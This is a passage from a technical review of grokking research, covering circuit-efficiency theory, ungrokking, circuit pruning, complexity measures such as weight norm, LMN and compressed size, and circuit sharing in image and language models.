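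This explains why the network eventually generalises, but explaining the delay also requires assuming that the network learns the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation in a simulation with two competing circuits. When the general circuit was more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss.

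The theory also predicts how the outcome depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit must store something for nearly every new example, so the weight norm it needs grows with the dataset, while a general circuit already gets new examples right and needs no more. Memorising should therefore require less weight norm than generalising when there are very few examples, and more when there are many. The critical dataset size is the point at which both require the same weight norm. The argument resembles the one from description length, with weight norm in place of bits.

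### Making a network lose its ability to generalise

Varma and colleagues tested the claim about the parameter norm each circuit needs by training networks that contained only one kind. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large datasets, which made them rely almost entirely on the rotation algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the norm the generalising networks needed stayed the same. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones.

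More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until they got every one right, then continued with a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the sums outside the subset fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy inside it stayed at 100%. This effect, which they call ungrokking, occurred even though the subset gave the network nothing new to learn. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicts, since it should affect how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more efficient. They also found ungrokking on many other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

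Near the critical dataset size, the network might also end up using both circuits, which the theory allows but does not require. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at middling test accuracy after a delay, including one at 83%.

These are strong tests, because Varma and colleagues derived the predictions from the theory and knew of no earlier report of either behaviour. But a single critical dataset size is too simple an account, as they acknowledge. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the result also depends on where training starts, the efficiency of each circuit cannot fully explain it.

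An experiment by Nanda and colleagues fits the theory less well. They trained networks on 30% of the sums modulo 53, which is about 840 examples. The networks did not generalise with the usual weight decay, but they did when it was five times as strong. According to the theory, the strength of weight decay should affect only how quickly networks generalise. The networks with weaker weight decay may have needed longer training, since small datasets and weak weight decay both slow grokking.

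Ungrokking is also evidence against a rival explanation. In the untested proposal *Hypothesis*, Pope (2022) suggests that gradient descent prefers general circuits because more training examples reinforce them, and that many narrow circuits gradually merge into broader ones. He expected weight decay to weaken narrow circuits more than general ones. In ungrokking, the general circuit still gets every remaining example right, and each stored answer applies to only one or two of them, yet the network comes to rely on the stored answers. The number of examples that reinforce a circuit therefore cannot explain the outcome unless the explanation also considers how large the circuit's weights need to be.

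Pope's idea of merging may still apply to other tasks. Rohin Shah, who later worked on the circuit-efficiency theory, replied that merging probably describes how most networks learn. He suspected that grokking appears only on tasks with no useful solution between memorising and the true one. Varma and colleagues also assume this of their arithmetic tasks, but they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

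### Simplification or weight decay?

Varma and colleagues regard their theory as a version of the idea that training favours the simpler solution. However, "simpler" here means producing the same logits with a smaller weight norm, which need not mean having fewer edges. In their simulation, both circuits are fixed lookup tables, and the general one differs only in that it gives the right answers for new inputs, needs a smaller weight norm and is learned more slowly. The simulation reproduces grokking although no computation in it becomes simpler. The theory therefore requires circuits that differ in weight norm and learning speed, and a penalty on weight norm, but it does not require the general circuit to be small.

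Nanda and colleagues also ran experiments that distinguish small norm from small circuits. They replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which ought to favour circuits with few edges, but the networks did not grok at any of the three strengths tried. With dropout, the networks grokked in all three runs at each of two settings.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that the rotation algorithm needs computation spread over many neurons. In their main network, 433 of the 512 neurons each respond mostly to a single frequency. The circuit therefore has few nodes if we count frequencies, but many if we count neurons. A penalty that removes neurons could make the algorithm harder to learn. But the L1 penalties were strong, and a weaker one might have had a different effect.

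The networks trained with dropout are a further difficulty, because they generalised without becoming sparse even in terms of frequencies. The Gini coefficient measures this sparsity from 0 (all frequencies equally strong) to 1 (a few dominate). In the input layer, it was 0.76 for a network trained with weight decay on 40% of the sums, but only about 0.25 for two dropout networks whose test loss was even lower. Generalisation on this task therefore does not require a sparse set of frequencies.

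The early complicated stage is not necessary. When trained on at least 60% of the sums modulo 113, or 30% of those modulo 401, the network generalised immediately instead of first fitting only the training data. Training therefore had no memorised solution to remove.

In the standard grokking runs, both simplification and explicit regularisation play a part. Weight decay drives the change and removes the memorised solution, which leaves the network simpler overall. This removal causes the jump in test accuracy, but only because the rotation circuit already exists. Training builds that circuit alongside the memorised lookup table, not by simplifying the table. If weight decay could delete the memorised answers at epoch 1,000, before the circuit had formed, the network would have no way to do the task.

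The circuits themselves may also become more efficient. In one run by Varma and colleagues, both circuits' logits for the correct answer rose between steps 200 and 1,500, while the total weight norm fell. They suggest that training may have been removing irrelevant weights. They acknowledge that their method of separating the two circuits is imperfect because it tends to credit the general circuit with some of the memorising circuit's output.

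Ungrokking shows that a preference for efficient computation can produce generalisation only if there are enough data to make memorising less efficient than the general circuit. When the dataset is small, memorising is more efficient, so the same weight decay that once favoured the general circuit favours a memorising one instead.

### A thousand neurons reduced to six

A parity task gives a clearer case of a circuit with fewer parts. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks whose input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three of them, and the network had to learn which three from 1,000 training examples. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained with weight decay.

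To measure how many neurons a network used, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights, as many as they could without changing any of its predictions. The number left fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. The five runs ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Researchers can calculate this number from the training data alone and, unlike restricted loss, it does not require knowledge of the final circuit.

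The neurons that had dominated before grew slightly and then died away, while a largely different set grew rapidly just before the jump. The small circuit was therefore again a replacement for the earlier one, not a trimmed version of it. Weight decay shrank most of the network, but the neurons that took over had to grow.

The result was small, though not the smallest possible. If X is the sum of the three relevant inputs and σ is the ReLU function, four neurons are enough, since

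output = 1 + 2σ(X − 1) − σ(X + 1) − σ(−X − 1)

where the first neuron supplies the constant 1. For inputs of 1, 1 and −1, X is 1 and the output is 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1, which is their product. None of the five networks found this solution. Six and eight neurons match two other constructions that recognise particular combinations of the three inputs, so Merrill and colleagues speculate that the networks use something similar.

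The number of neurons fell as test accuracy rose, so the timing does not show which caused the other. The growth of the new circuit could have caused both. Once a few neurons dominate the output, the rest stop affecting any prediction, so the count falls. If those few neurons compute the right function, test accuracy rises as well.

Merrill and colleagues also warn against treating the early stage as pure memorisation. In a separate experiment with addition, a transformer's test accuracy was already well above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, as if the network treated a + b and b + a as the same sum. With division, where order matters, early test accuracy was close to zero. The network had therefore learned that order doesn't matter in addition before it learned the rest of the task.

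### Different algorithms for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks can learn the same function with different algorithms. The paper trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Attention controls how a transformer combines information from different inputs. Transformers with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, while those whose attention could not vary with the input used a different one, the Pizza. If training always moved towards the simplest computation, they should have ended up with much the same algorithm.

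The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 2 + 6, 3 + 5 and 10 + 10 all give 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible sum has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

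A network can cover such failures by using several circles at once. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave only 32.8% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also found three spare circles that seem designed to handle the pairs that are difficult for the three main ones, though they hardly affected the final answers. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the spare circles alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the spare circles formed early to compensate for the main ones' weaknesses, and that weight decay later pruned them from the computation.

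That would closely match the simplification hypothesis, since a general circuit would start out larger than it needs to be and then shrink. But it is a conjecture about training, based on what remained in the finished network. The choice between the two algorithms also does not obviously reflect a preference for the simpler one, because which one is simpler depends on the operations the architecture provides. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The choice also changed abruptly when Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width or the strength of its attention.

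### A general circuit that shrank later

*MINAR* provides the most direct evidence about whether a general circuit has to shrink before the network can generalise. Its shortest-path network did well on test data by about epoch 1,000, and L1 regularisation pruned the circuit afterwards. The network learned two steps of the Bellman-Ford method. For each place on a map, a step adds each neighbour's known distance to the length of the road connecting them, then keeps the smallest total. The architecture already took the minimum, so the network mainly had to learn to add.

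The network trained on a few small maps with at most six places and was tested on maps with up to 200. At several points in training, the researchers extracted circuits from the 18,240 possible edges that were sufficient for the task.

| Epoch | Edges in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training (same circuit in place by 3,000) | 10 | 0.0545 |

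The circuit lost 63 of its 73 edges, or 86%, leaving the theoretical minimum of ten for this network, while its test loss fell by only about 6%. In four more runs from different starting weights, the final circuit again generalised later than the network. In a version of the task where the second half of each step was slightly harder, the circuit still had 20 edges at epoch 10,000 and ended with 17, long after the network had generalised.

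The circuit in the shortest-path network needed its extra edges at the time, so they were not leftover memorisation. They were helping to give right answers, which left little for pruning to improve. This is the main difference from modular addition, where weight decay raised test accuracy by removing parts that were giving wrong answers on new examples.

The claim that simplification causes generalisation therefore has to be narrowed. Removing a rival computation can cause a network to generalise if it already has a general circuit, but making the general circuit itself smaller did not have that effect in this case. A small circuit can still guarantee the right algorithm. *MINAR* builds on a result by Nerem and colleagues that a network of this kind must implement Bellman-Ford if it fits a carefully chosen training set under a sparsity penalty. But the network was already generalising well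 when it had seven times the minimum number of edges.

The network may already have simplified before epoch 1,000. The L1 penalty was active throughout training, so it may have helped the network to generalise as well as pruning it afterwards, but only a comparison run could show whether it did.

Another experiment in the study shows how a small circuit can contain a mistake that testing misses. The researchers trained a network to find shortest distances and to predict whether each place was reachable. Its circuit for both tasks had only 11 edges, because it judged reachability by checking whether the estimated distance was below a fixed threshold. This gave perfect accuracy on the test maps, but on a map with long enough roads, the same rule would presumably classify a reachable place as unreachable.

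## Which measure of complexity tracks generalisation

In the studies of small networks, Varma and colleagues measured simplicity by weight norm, Merrill and colleagues by the number of neurons, and *MINAR* by the number of edges. Other researchers have looked for a single number that is easy to compute for a whole network and falls as the network generalises. Weight norm is the easiest to compute, but some networks generalise while their norm rises, and others fail to generalise while it falls. Measures of the computation's complexity have tracked generalisation better so far, though only on small tasks.

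### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) traced delayed generalisation to weights that are too large at the start of training. To isolate the effect of the weight norm, they rescaled the weights after every training step to keep their norm fixed, and trained until the loss settled. They repeated this at many norms to get curves of training loss and test loss against the norm.

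Training loss plotted against weight norm is shaped like an L. It is high when the norm is too small to fit the data, then drops to almost zero and stays there, since a network can always have extra weights that do nothing. Test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point at a moderate norm. Above that norm, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

A network that starts there fits the training data quickly. The training loss is then so flat that weight decay is almost the only thing still changing the weights. If the weight decay has strength γ, the norm shrinks like e^(−γt), so getting from a starting norm w₀ to the best norm w_c takes a time of

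t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

For a starting norm twice the best one, this is 0.69/γ. Weight decay that is ten times weaker makes the wait ten times longer.

The test used a small network that had to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When its weights started at half the standard norm, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay (γ). When they started at twice the standard norm, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with γ = 0.03, and generalised sooner with γ = 1. The time it took to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

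Large starting weights and small training sets also produced grokking outside arithmetic:

| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | Larger than standard | Test accuracy rises long after the network fits the training data |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 × standard | Fits within 100 steps, begins to generalise at about 1,000 |
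| Properties of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 × standard | Test loss drops sharply at about 10,000 steps |

Networks with standard starting weights showed no such delay on any of these tasks. The molecule network had no weight decay, so something else must have led it to generalise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute its generalisation to implicit regularisation.

In *Omnigrok*, standard starting weights are enough for a transformer to grok addition modulo 113. The weight norm rose while the transformer memorised, then fell below its starting value as it generalised. With the norm fixed throughout at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This is good evidence that the norm affects the delay between memorising and generalising, because the experiment changed the norm directly instead of only observing it. But the norm was constant in that run, so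 it could not have indicated when the network generalised. The paper's conference version describes the effect of weight norm on the generalisation gap as "a cause" of grokking, which leaves room for other causes.

### Counting linear pieces

One objection to weight norm is that it does not measure information or computation. A network with only linear layers always computes a linear function, however large its weights are. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, proposed the linear mapping number (LMN) instead. It builds on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so a network with more regions is more complicated. The LMN extends this idea to networks with smooth activations, which have no sharply separated regions. The calculation has five steps:

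1. Take two inputs and 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
2. Run the network on these points. For each output, calculate r², the squared correlation between the output and the position along the line, and average it over the outputs. A straight line gives 1 and a symmetric parabola gives 0.
3. Do this for every pair of inputs and put the results in a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
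4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, ignore any minus signs, and divide by their total so that they add up to 1. Call the results pᵢ.
5. Calculate the entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

With two inputs, the matrix has one unknown value, c, and the pᵢ are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. If c = 1, one linear mapping covers both inputs and the LMN is 1. If c = 0, the LMN is 2. If c = 0.5, the pᵢ are 0.75 and 0.25, S is 0.81 and the LMN is about 1.75. If many inputs fall into three equal groups, each with its own linear mapping and no linear connection between groups, the LMN is 3.

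Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks with weight decay on addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and XOR on five-digit binary numbers (XOR gives 1 if two digits differ). On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. During this phase, its relation to test loss was nearly linear, while the relation between L2 norm (the usual weight norm) and test loss was complicated and nonlinear.

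They show this in plots and give no correlation coefficients. A straight line is also weaker evidence than it seems, because straightness depends on the scale. If test loss is proportional to the LMN, it cannot also be proportional to the entropy S, an equally reasonable measure of the same thing. A curved relation could predict test loss just as well, provided it was the same in every run.

In the XOR task, the LMN rose again from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalised, then fell. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest the network has two ways to handle each digit. It can treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, which gives three cases per digit and 15 in total, or treat them separately, which gives 20. They did not examine the circuits to check this. If they are right, the network temporarily adopted a more complicated solution that generalised just as well.

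How well the LMN tracks generalisation also depends on the layer. The main results use the LMN of the computation from the first hidden layer to the output. In modular addition, the LMNs for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) and for the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation, so they did not show the later change. On a new task, researchers would need some way to choose the layer before they knew when the network generalised.

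The LMN does not measure circuit size. A linear classifier for CIFAR10 has 30,720 edges but an LMN of 1. The LMN depends only on the function from the chosen layer to the output, so two circuits that compute this function in different ways have the same LMN.

The modular addition result fits one part of the simplification hypothesis. The network was nearly linear at the start, more complicated after memorising at step 200, and simpler again after generalising at step 7,600.

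### The size of a compressed network

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file they could compress a network into without changing its training loss much. Their measure is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on this length.

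Compressing the raw weights is not informative, because most of the file records random detail left over from the initial weights and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed detail that the network did not need:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation wherever this saves space. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but a version of rank 10 takes only 6,400 numbers.
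2. Round the numbers to multiples of a step size Δ.
3. Reject the result if the loss has changed by ε or more.
4. Compress the remaining numbers with bzip2, a standard file compressor.

A search program tries different ranks and values of Δ, and the size of the smallest acceptable file is the measure of complexity. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

The main results use ε = 1, which is a loose tolerance. If the original network has a training loss near zero, the compressed one can have a loss of almost 1, compared with 4.7 for random guessing among 113 answers. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 37%. The measure therefore describes a rough version of the network, but the same pattern appeared with other values of ε.

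In one study, researchers trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. With the researchers' regulariser, the networks' compressed size rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it rose and tended to stay high, and the networks never generalised.

The result depends on good compression. Rounding the weights without low-rank approximations made the compressed files about twice as large, and the rise and fall in measured complexity disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A curve can therefore stay flat because the compressor misses a real change, or fall because the network has become better suited to that compressor.

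### Penalising effective rank

The regulariser follows from a calculation of how much a weight can store. If a weight can take values up to λ and only differences of at least δ matter, it stores about log₂(λ/δ) bits. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 6.6 bits. Halving λ, as weight decay might, reduces this by only one bit, while making δ ten times larger reduces it by 3.3 bits. A network with small weights can therefore still store a lot of information in small differences between them, which is why DeMoss and colleagues consider the L2 norm an insufficient measure of complexity.

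To make δ larger, they add random noise to the weights whenever the network computes its outputs, so that very small differences between weights become useless. They also penalise the spectral entropy of each weight matrix,

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

where the sᵢ are the matrix's singular values divided by their sum. The quantity e^H is the effective rank. With four equal singular values, it is 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Unlike ordinary rank, it changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it.

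The full regulariser combines the entropy penalty, the noise and ordinary weight decay. It produced networks with lower effective rank and smaller compressed size than weight decay alone, and all of them generalised. It also gave the best guarantees on test error, though these were still useless. With 20% of the pairs used for training, the bound that DeMoss and colleagues use allows an error rate of 100% or more unless the compressed network takes up fewer than about 5,100 bits (640 bytes).

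Networks with weight decay alone also generalised, so the experiment does not show that penalising complexity determined whether networks generalised. The smaller files are also partly a result of the method, since the regulariser lowers effective rank and the compressor uses low-rank approximations. The experiment shows that the regulariser can make these networks much more compressible without stopping them from generalising.

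### Penalties that increase the norm

A network can generalise while its L2 norm rises, as in the two-weight network with the training example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent from (0, 0) gets close to (1, 2) in ten steps, but if only the second input matters, the right solution is (0, 2.5). Adding an L1 penalty of strength 0.001 to the loss pushes both weights down equally, while the training loss keeps them close to the line of solutions. As a result, w₁ falls by about 0.00004 per step and w₂ rises by half as much. After about 25,000 steps, the weights are close to (0, 2.5) and the network generalises.

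| | After about 10 steps | After about 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean norm | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Answer for inputs 3 and 1 (correct: 2.5) | 5 | 2.5 |

This is grokking, but the Euclidean norm rises. Weight decay would not help, because (1, 2) already has the smallest norm of any solution that fits.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) proved a general result about gradient descent with a small penalty. Under certain conditions on the loss at the start of training, it first fits the data near its starting point and then slowly reduces the penalised quantity. The second phase takes time proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. Grokking occurs if the solution with the smallest penalty is also the one that generalises.

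Test error can drop suddenly as the weight norm falls without the network generalising successfully. In one experiment, a network had to recover 100 unknown weights, only 5 of them non-zero, from 30 training examples. With an L1 penalty, it fitted the examples long before it recovered the correct weights. With weight decay and large starting weights, the norm fell and test error dropped abruptly, but the network never reached the correct solution. Weight decay shrank all the weights without removing the unnecessary ones.

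The penalty also has to suit the task. Notsawo and colleagues used the nuclear norm for low-rank tables, and an L1 penalty produced grokking only if the table was extremely sparse. This limits what we can conclude about simplicity in general, because a solution may be simple in one sense but not in another.

They also trained a non-linear network on addition modulo 97. It grokked with an L1 penalty, with weight decay and with a nuclear-norm penalty. Under the L1 penalty, its L2 norm increased even though it generalised. Nanda and colleagues had found no grokking with L1 penalties in their transformer. Since this network did grok with one, the transformer's failure probably came from its architecture or the strength of the penalty, not from a general conflict between modular addition and sparse weights.

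### Grokking without a penalty

Some networks generalise late without any regularisation penalty. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm increased during training.

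One explanation for grokking, in which a network generalises long after it fits its training data, is that the network starts in the kernel regime and later leaves it. In that regime, the network fits its data with nearly fixed features. If those features suit the task badly, it can fit the training examples but not generalise. As training continues, the features change and test loss falls. Suppose the correct answer depends on the square of one combination of 100 inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a network with fixed features needs about 100² = 10,000 examples, but one that learns features needs only about 100. If the number of examples is between these two, the network can generalise only after its features change, so grokking occurs when they change slowly.

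Kumar and colleagues controlled how soon the features change by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. The weights have to move further if it is small, and the features change early. Adjusting this constant made grokking appear or disappear on the square task, on MNIST and in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, while the starting norm stayed the same. It also removed the delay in *Omnigrok*'s imitation task with doubled starting weights.

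Kumar and colleagues explain the results in *Omnigrok* differently. In their account, large starting weights delay generalisation because they keep the network in the kernel regime, and scaling up the output does the same. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights has roughly the same effect as multiplying the output by four. The starting norm matters in both accounts, but in this one it does not need to fall afterwards.

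In Kumar and colleagues' square task, the network also simplifies in a way that weight norm does not capture. At the start, the hidden units respond to all directions in the input space about equally. By the time the network generalises, they have aligned with the one direction that the task depends on. The average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the hidden units, where wᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i, starts near the identity matrix, with rank 100, and has rank 1 in the ideal solution. Its effective rank should therefore fall sharply even though the weight norm rises. Kumar and colleagues do not present this as evidence for simplification, but it is closer to the hypothesis than a fall in total norm would be, because it concerns the feature that the task depends on.

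### When the computer rounds the loss to zero

Even if grokking can happen without a penalty, many experiments seemed to need weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this was because rounding errors were stopping the training.

The usual classification loss uses softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it unchanged. So if the correct answer's logit is more than about 16 above another, the other's exponential is too small by comparison to change the total. Once this happens to every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the training example no longer strengthens the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

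After a network without weight decay classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits until the gradients vanish. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

In modular addition, test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began. Collapse began earlier with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit numbers, where it requires a gap of about 36 between logits. The 64-bit network reached higher test accuracy. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, giving 11 for a logit of 10 where the exponential gives about 22,000. Networks trained with this function grokked without regularisation on three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113, while their weight norm increased substantially.

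In another experiment, removing the part of each gradient that only scaled up the logits made the network generalise quickly, without a long memorising stage. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the arithmetic accurate and limiting useless growth of the logits. Neither effect has much to do with favouring simple circuits.

A rising total norm does not by itself refute the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, because a network becomes more efficient if its logits grow faster than its norm. But the theory relies on weight decay, so it cannot explain grokking in networks trained without it.

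### What the correlations can show

During grokking, many properties of a network change at about the same time as test loss. The number of training steps remaining also falls as test loss falls, but nobody would call it a cause. A strong correlation within one training run is therefore weak evidence that a measure explains generalisation. Experiments that change the training procedure are more informative, and for weight norm there are now several:

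| Study | Change to training | Weight norm | Generalises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Michaud and Tegmark | Norm held constant | Constant | Yes, almost without delay |
| Notsawo and colleagues | L1 penalty, modular addition | Rises | Yes, late |
| Kumar and colleagues | No penalty, squared error | Rises | Yes, late |
| Prieto and colleagues | No penalty, modified softmax | Rises | Yes, late |
| Notsawo and colleagues | Weight decay only, sparse task | Falls | No |

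A falling norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The evidence here includes no similar counterexamples for the linear mapping number or compressed size, but both have been tested less. The most useful test would be to measure both in networks that generalise without a weight penalty while their norm rises. If compressed size still fell in those networks, it would be a better indicator than norm, and weight decay could not explain the fall.

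Even if a measure of the whole network's complexity tracked generalisation perfectly, it would not test the claim about important features. In modular addition, a table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. If the rotation circuit takes 1,000 bits, the total would rise to 27,000 as the circuit forms, then fall to 1,000 when weight decay removes the table. The network as a whole would become far simpler, although the circuit for the important features had only grown.

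A network's total complexity can also rise while the circuit for an important feature gets simpler. If that circuit shrinks from 2,000 bits to 1,000 while the network memorises 500 exceptions at 10 bits each, the total rises by 4,000 bits. A measure of the whole network would not show the simplification. The learning coefficient has the same limitation when researchers estimate it for all the weights together.

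Liu, Zhong and Tegmark point out that the LMN also applies to parts of a network, so researchers could in principle calculate it for a single feature. The researchers would first have to decide which part of the network computes that feature and keep this choice fixed throughout training, as they would when counting edges.

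## Evidence from image and language models

Most of the evidence for simplification so far comes from tasks with a known correct algorithm, such as modular addition or finding shortest paths. No such algorithm is known for photographs or ordinary text, so researchers cannot check whether a large model's circuit is close to the smallest possible. Instead, they have mostly studied whether models reuse parts, whether they handle similar inputs in the same way, and what happens when some of their weights are removed. Nearly all of these studies examine only finished models, so they can show that a trained network is simple in some respect but not that training made it simpler.

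### Shared parts in image classifiers

*Zoom In*, a 2020 study by Olah and colleagues, traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its dog-head unit gets input from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and some of the network's circuits carry out simple logic such as AND and OR. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* stresses that the network reuses its parts. For example, the edge detectors that help it find wheels also help it find faces and buildings. If each of the thousand categories needed 50 edge detectors of its own, the network would need 50,000, but with sharing it might need only 50.

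This is weak evidence for the simplification hypothesis, because some of the sharing is built into the architecture. All thousand categories use the same early layers, so the network never had a thousand separate sets of edge detectors for training to merge.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, also share parts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted circuits for recognising each of ten classes and for telling two classes apart. Most edges in the circuits for telling two classes apart also appeared in the circuits for both individual classes.

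Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) link sharing to generalisation more directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained versions of CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, on photographs and several other styles of picture, leaving out some classes in one style. For example, a network might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats, then be tested on sketches of dogs. Networks trained on many styles did moderately well, correctly classifying 28.1% of sketches from the missing classes. They failed on "quickdraw" doodles. One network got 46.2% of doodles right for classes included in its doodle training data, but only 0.7% for the others.

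To find out why, Kempf and colleagues extracted a circuit for each class in each style by taking the neurons with the largest effect on the prediction and adding the neurons that most influenced those. They then compared the circuits as graphs. On a standard measure of graph similarity, the doodle circuits scored 0.218 and the circuits for other styles scored 0.268. The network's final representations of doodles still lined up with those of other pictures, so the difference was in the computation that produced them.

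They conclude that generalisation requires enough shared circuitry. However, the difference in similarity is small and involves one style, doodles, which look very unlike the other pictures. That could explain both the separate circuits and the failure to generalise. Circuits can also share more edges without getting smaller. If the circuits for photographed dogs and sketched dogs have 100 edges each and share 50, the network uses 150 edges for dogs instead of 200, but each circuit still has 100. Training that increased the sharing would therefore simplify how the network computes "dog" if "dog" counts as one feature, but not if each style of dog counts as a separate feature.

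### How language models add

A language model that has learned addition properly should use much the same circuit for similar sums. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this in Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion weights. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun estimated how much ablating each of the model's roughly 79,000 edges would change its performance, and ranked the edges by this effect. Sun then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

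With a threshold of 0.6, the 64 types fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number formed one family, and those with a longer second number formed another. Swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although a model with a general method should do equally well on both, since a + b equals b + a. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed a single family, so the model does use some of the same computation for every sum.

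Sun found something similar in phi-1.5, a smaller model, on logical expressions. Parentheses make no difference to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but the model used a significantly different circuit when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the answer in expressions that also contain "and". The model also used different circuits with and without parentheses for these expressions, but its accuracy was more stable. A model therefore seems to benefit from using the same circuit for problems that need the same method, but not from using one circuit for everything.

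These results are correlations in a few models. If a model mostly guesses on some type of problem, the measured importance of its edges may be partly noise, so low accuracy could make circuits look different, rather than different circuits causing low accuracy. A consistent circuit is also not necessarily small, although Sun connects consistency with simplicity by arguing that duplicate mechanisms make a model's description longer. The study does not compare circuit sizes or follow them through training.

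How much tasks appear to share depends on the size of the components being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and suggests that this reuse could help the model generalise. But 14 of the 17 are MLP blocks, which are large groups of neurons within a layer. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to each task, and only a small fraction of the neurons recurred even across examples of the same task. Two tasks can therefore share a block but use different neurons inside it.

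Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, for example, one neuron might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another might favour answers that end in 2. Neither neuron computes the sum, but 82 is the only answer that both favour. They found that these heuristics were already the main source of arithmetic accuracy early in training, which makes it less likely that the model starts with a quite different, more complicated method.

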